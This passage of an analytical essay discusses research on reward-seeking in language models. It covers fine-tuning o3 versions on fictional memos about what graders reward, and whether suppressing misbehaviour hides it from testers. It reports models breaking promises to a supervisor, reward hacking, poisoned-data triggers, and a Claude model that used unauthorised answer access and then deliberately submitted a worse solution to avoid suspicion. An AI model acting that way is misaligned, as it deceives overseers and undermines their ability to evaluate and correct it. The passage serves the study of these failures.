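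Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This dependence, which they call reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a model that aims to do what its developer wants and one that aims for a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. They changed the model's beliefs through training. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may treat the statement as a trap.

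1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, which say that the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy from them. For any one feature of its behaviour, the gap between the two copies is

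$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \log\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

Here p_G is how often the feature appears in the copy whose documents said the grader prefers it and the developer prefers its opposite, and p_D is the rate for the copy with those preferences swapped. Using the logarithm of the odds stops the measure from flattening out near 0 or 100 per cent. A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference rather than the developer's.

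In the most revealing task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On the scale above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

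Neutral choices of coding style showed a similar trend across four saved versions and 14 sets of tasks. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with someone else's, but its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency to favour the grader. In an open-weight OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In a version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

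This is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the ones tested here, and the released version had safety training.

The promise experiment is particularly relevant to the causal-basis standard. The late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, so it would have looked fairly well treated on that task. But its honesty depended on that belief, and the opposite belief made it break nearly every promise. Højmark and colleagues suspect that ordinary training against misbehaviour could have the same result, teaching a reward-seeking model what its graders reward in one setting while it continues to act on what it thinks graders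 reward. More varied training might not help either, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gives the training nothing to correct.

### Whether suppression can be worse than no treatment

The harm-based argument implies that a suppressed tendency needs no further fix if it causes no harm. But suppression may also remove the signs a developer would have used to find the problem.

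1. Developers discover a model's harmful tendencies mainly from the behaviour they cause.
2. Safety training stops that behaviour most reliably in situations like its own examples, and standard tests often resemble those examples.
3. The tendency can survive and show itself in other situations.
4. A developer who sees clean tests is more likely to release the model and less likely to keep looking.
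5. So suppressing the behaviour can lead to more harm than leaving it visible.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of all tasks and the developer tests it on 200. The chance that it passes every test is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500, so the developer almost certainly finds the problem and withholds the model. Now suppose that safety training stops the misbehaviour in all but one kind of task, where the rate stays at 5 per cent. That kind makes up a tenth of real use but none of the tests. The model passes all 200 tests, so the developer releases it, and it misbehaves about 5,000 times over a million tasks.

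The training led to 90 per cent fewer cases than the 50,000 that releasing the untreated model would have caused, but 5,000 more than would really have happened without the training. The argument therefore has little force against a developer who would have released the model regardless.

It is also weaker when the developer already knows about the tendency, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the training, study it further, and be suspicious of clean results. The loss of warning signs matters most when a company applies safety training routinely, before anyone has looked at what the model does without it. Testers can measure a dangerous capability by switching off the safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's models. They can't switch off a trained-in character in the same way, so the nearest equivalent is to test a copy that hasn't had the training.

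A sceptic could reply that a tendency which never shows in realistic situations may not exist. Propensities are patterns in how behaviour varies with circumstances, and Mallen and Shlegeris themselves say that ascribing motives to a model is just a way of predicting what it will do. If the model will never meet a situation that leads it to deceive anyone, calling it "really" deceptive doesn't help predict its behaviour. Similarly, we don't call most people liars just because they would lie to a murderer who asked where their friend was hiding.

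This is a fair objection to some of the experiments. Hubinger and colleagues chose their own triggers, and a user is unlikely to happen to use the exact format that brought out the Hitler persona. A tendency that arose by accident and needed an equally strange cue might never matter unless someone discovered the cue and used it.

Other results fit the reply much less well, because tests can leave out realistic situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that up to 70 per cent of the misalignment survived when the model acted as an agent, which is how many people now use models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, which is a realistic thing for a user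 to say.

The evidence from o3 is more mixed. The belief that the set-up instilled is plausible, although a sceptic could call the set-up itself unrealistic because no ordinary user will train a model on thousands of fictional memos. After a late version of o3 learned from the memos that its grader rewarded finished tasks, it broke its promise about as often as before.

Models that nobody had altered for an experiment have also shown signs of such tendencies. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

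The sceptic is right about tendencies that no reachable situation would bring out, but a tester can rarely know that a tendency is one of them. If a model gives 800 clean answers to a set of questions, and the answers are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.4 per cent of the time on questions of that kind. That bound doesn't cover questions with a cue the tester didn't think of. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the cues without knowing which bad examples were in the training data. Some of the phrases that revived the Hitler persona shared only a few words with the original instruction.

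A developer can also look for signs in a model's internal activity instead of its outward behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic monitor that does this. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, it found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the internal activity away from the representation of the grader changed how the model behaved. If the persona selection model is right, similar monitors have a good chance of detecting deception too, because a model would represent the assistant's lies much as it represents the lies of characters in its pretraining text. But awareness of a grader isn't misbehaviour, and a developer who detects it still has to find out what the model would do if it thought nobody was grading.
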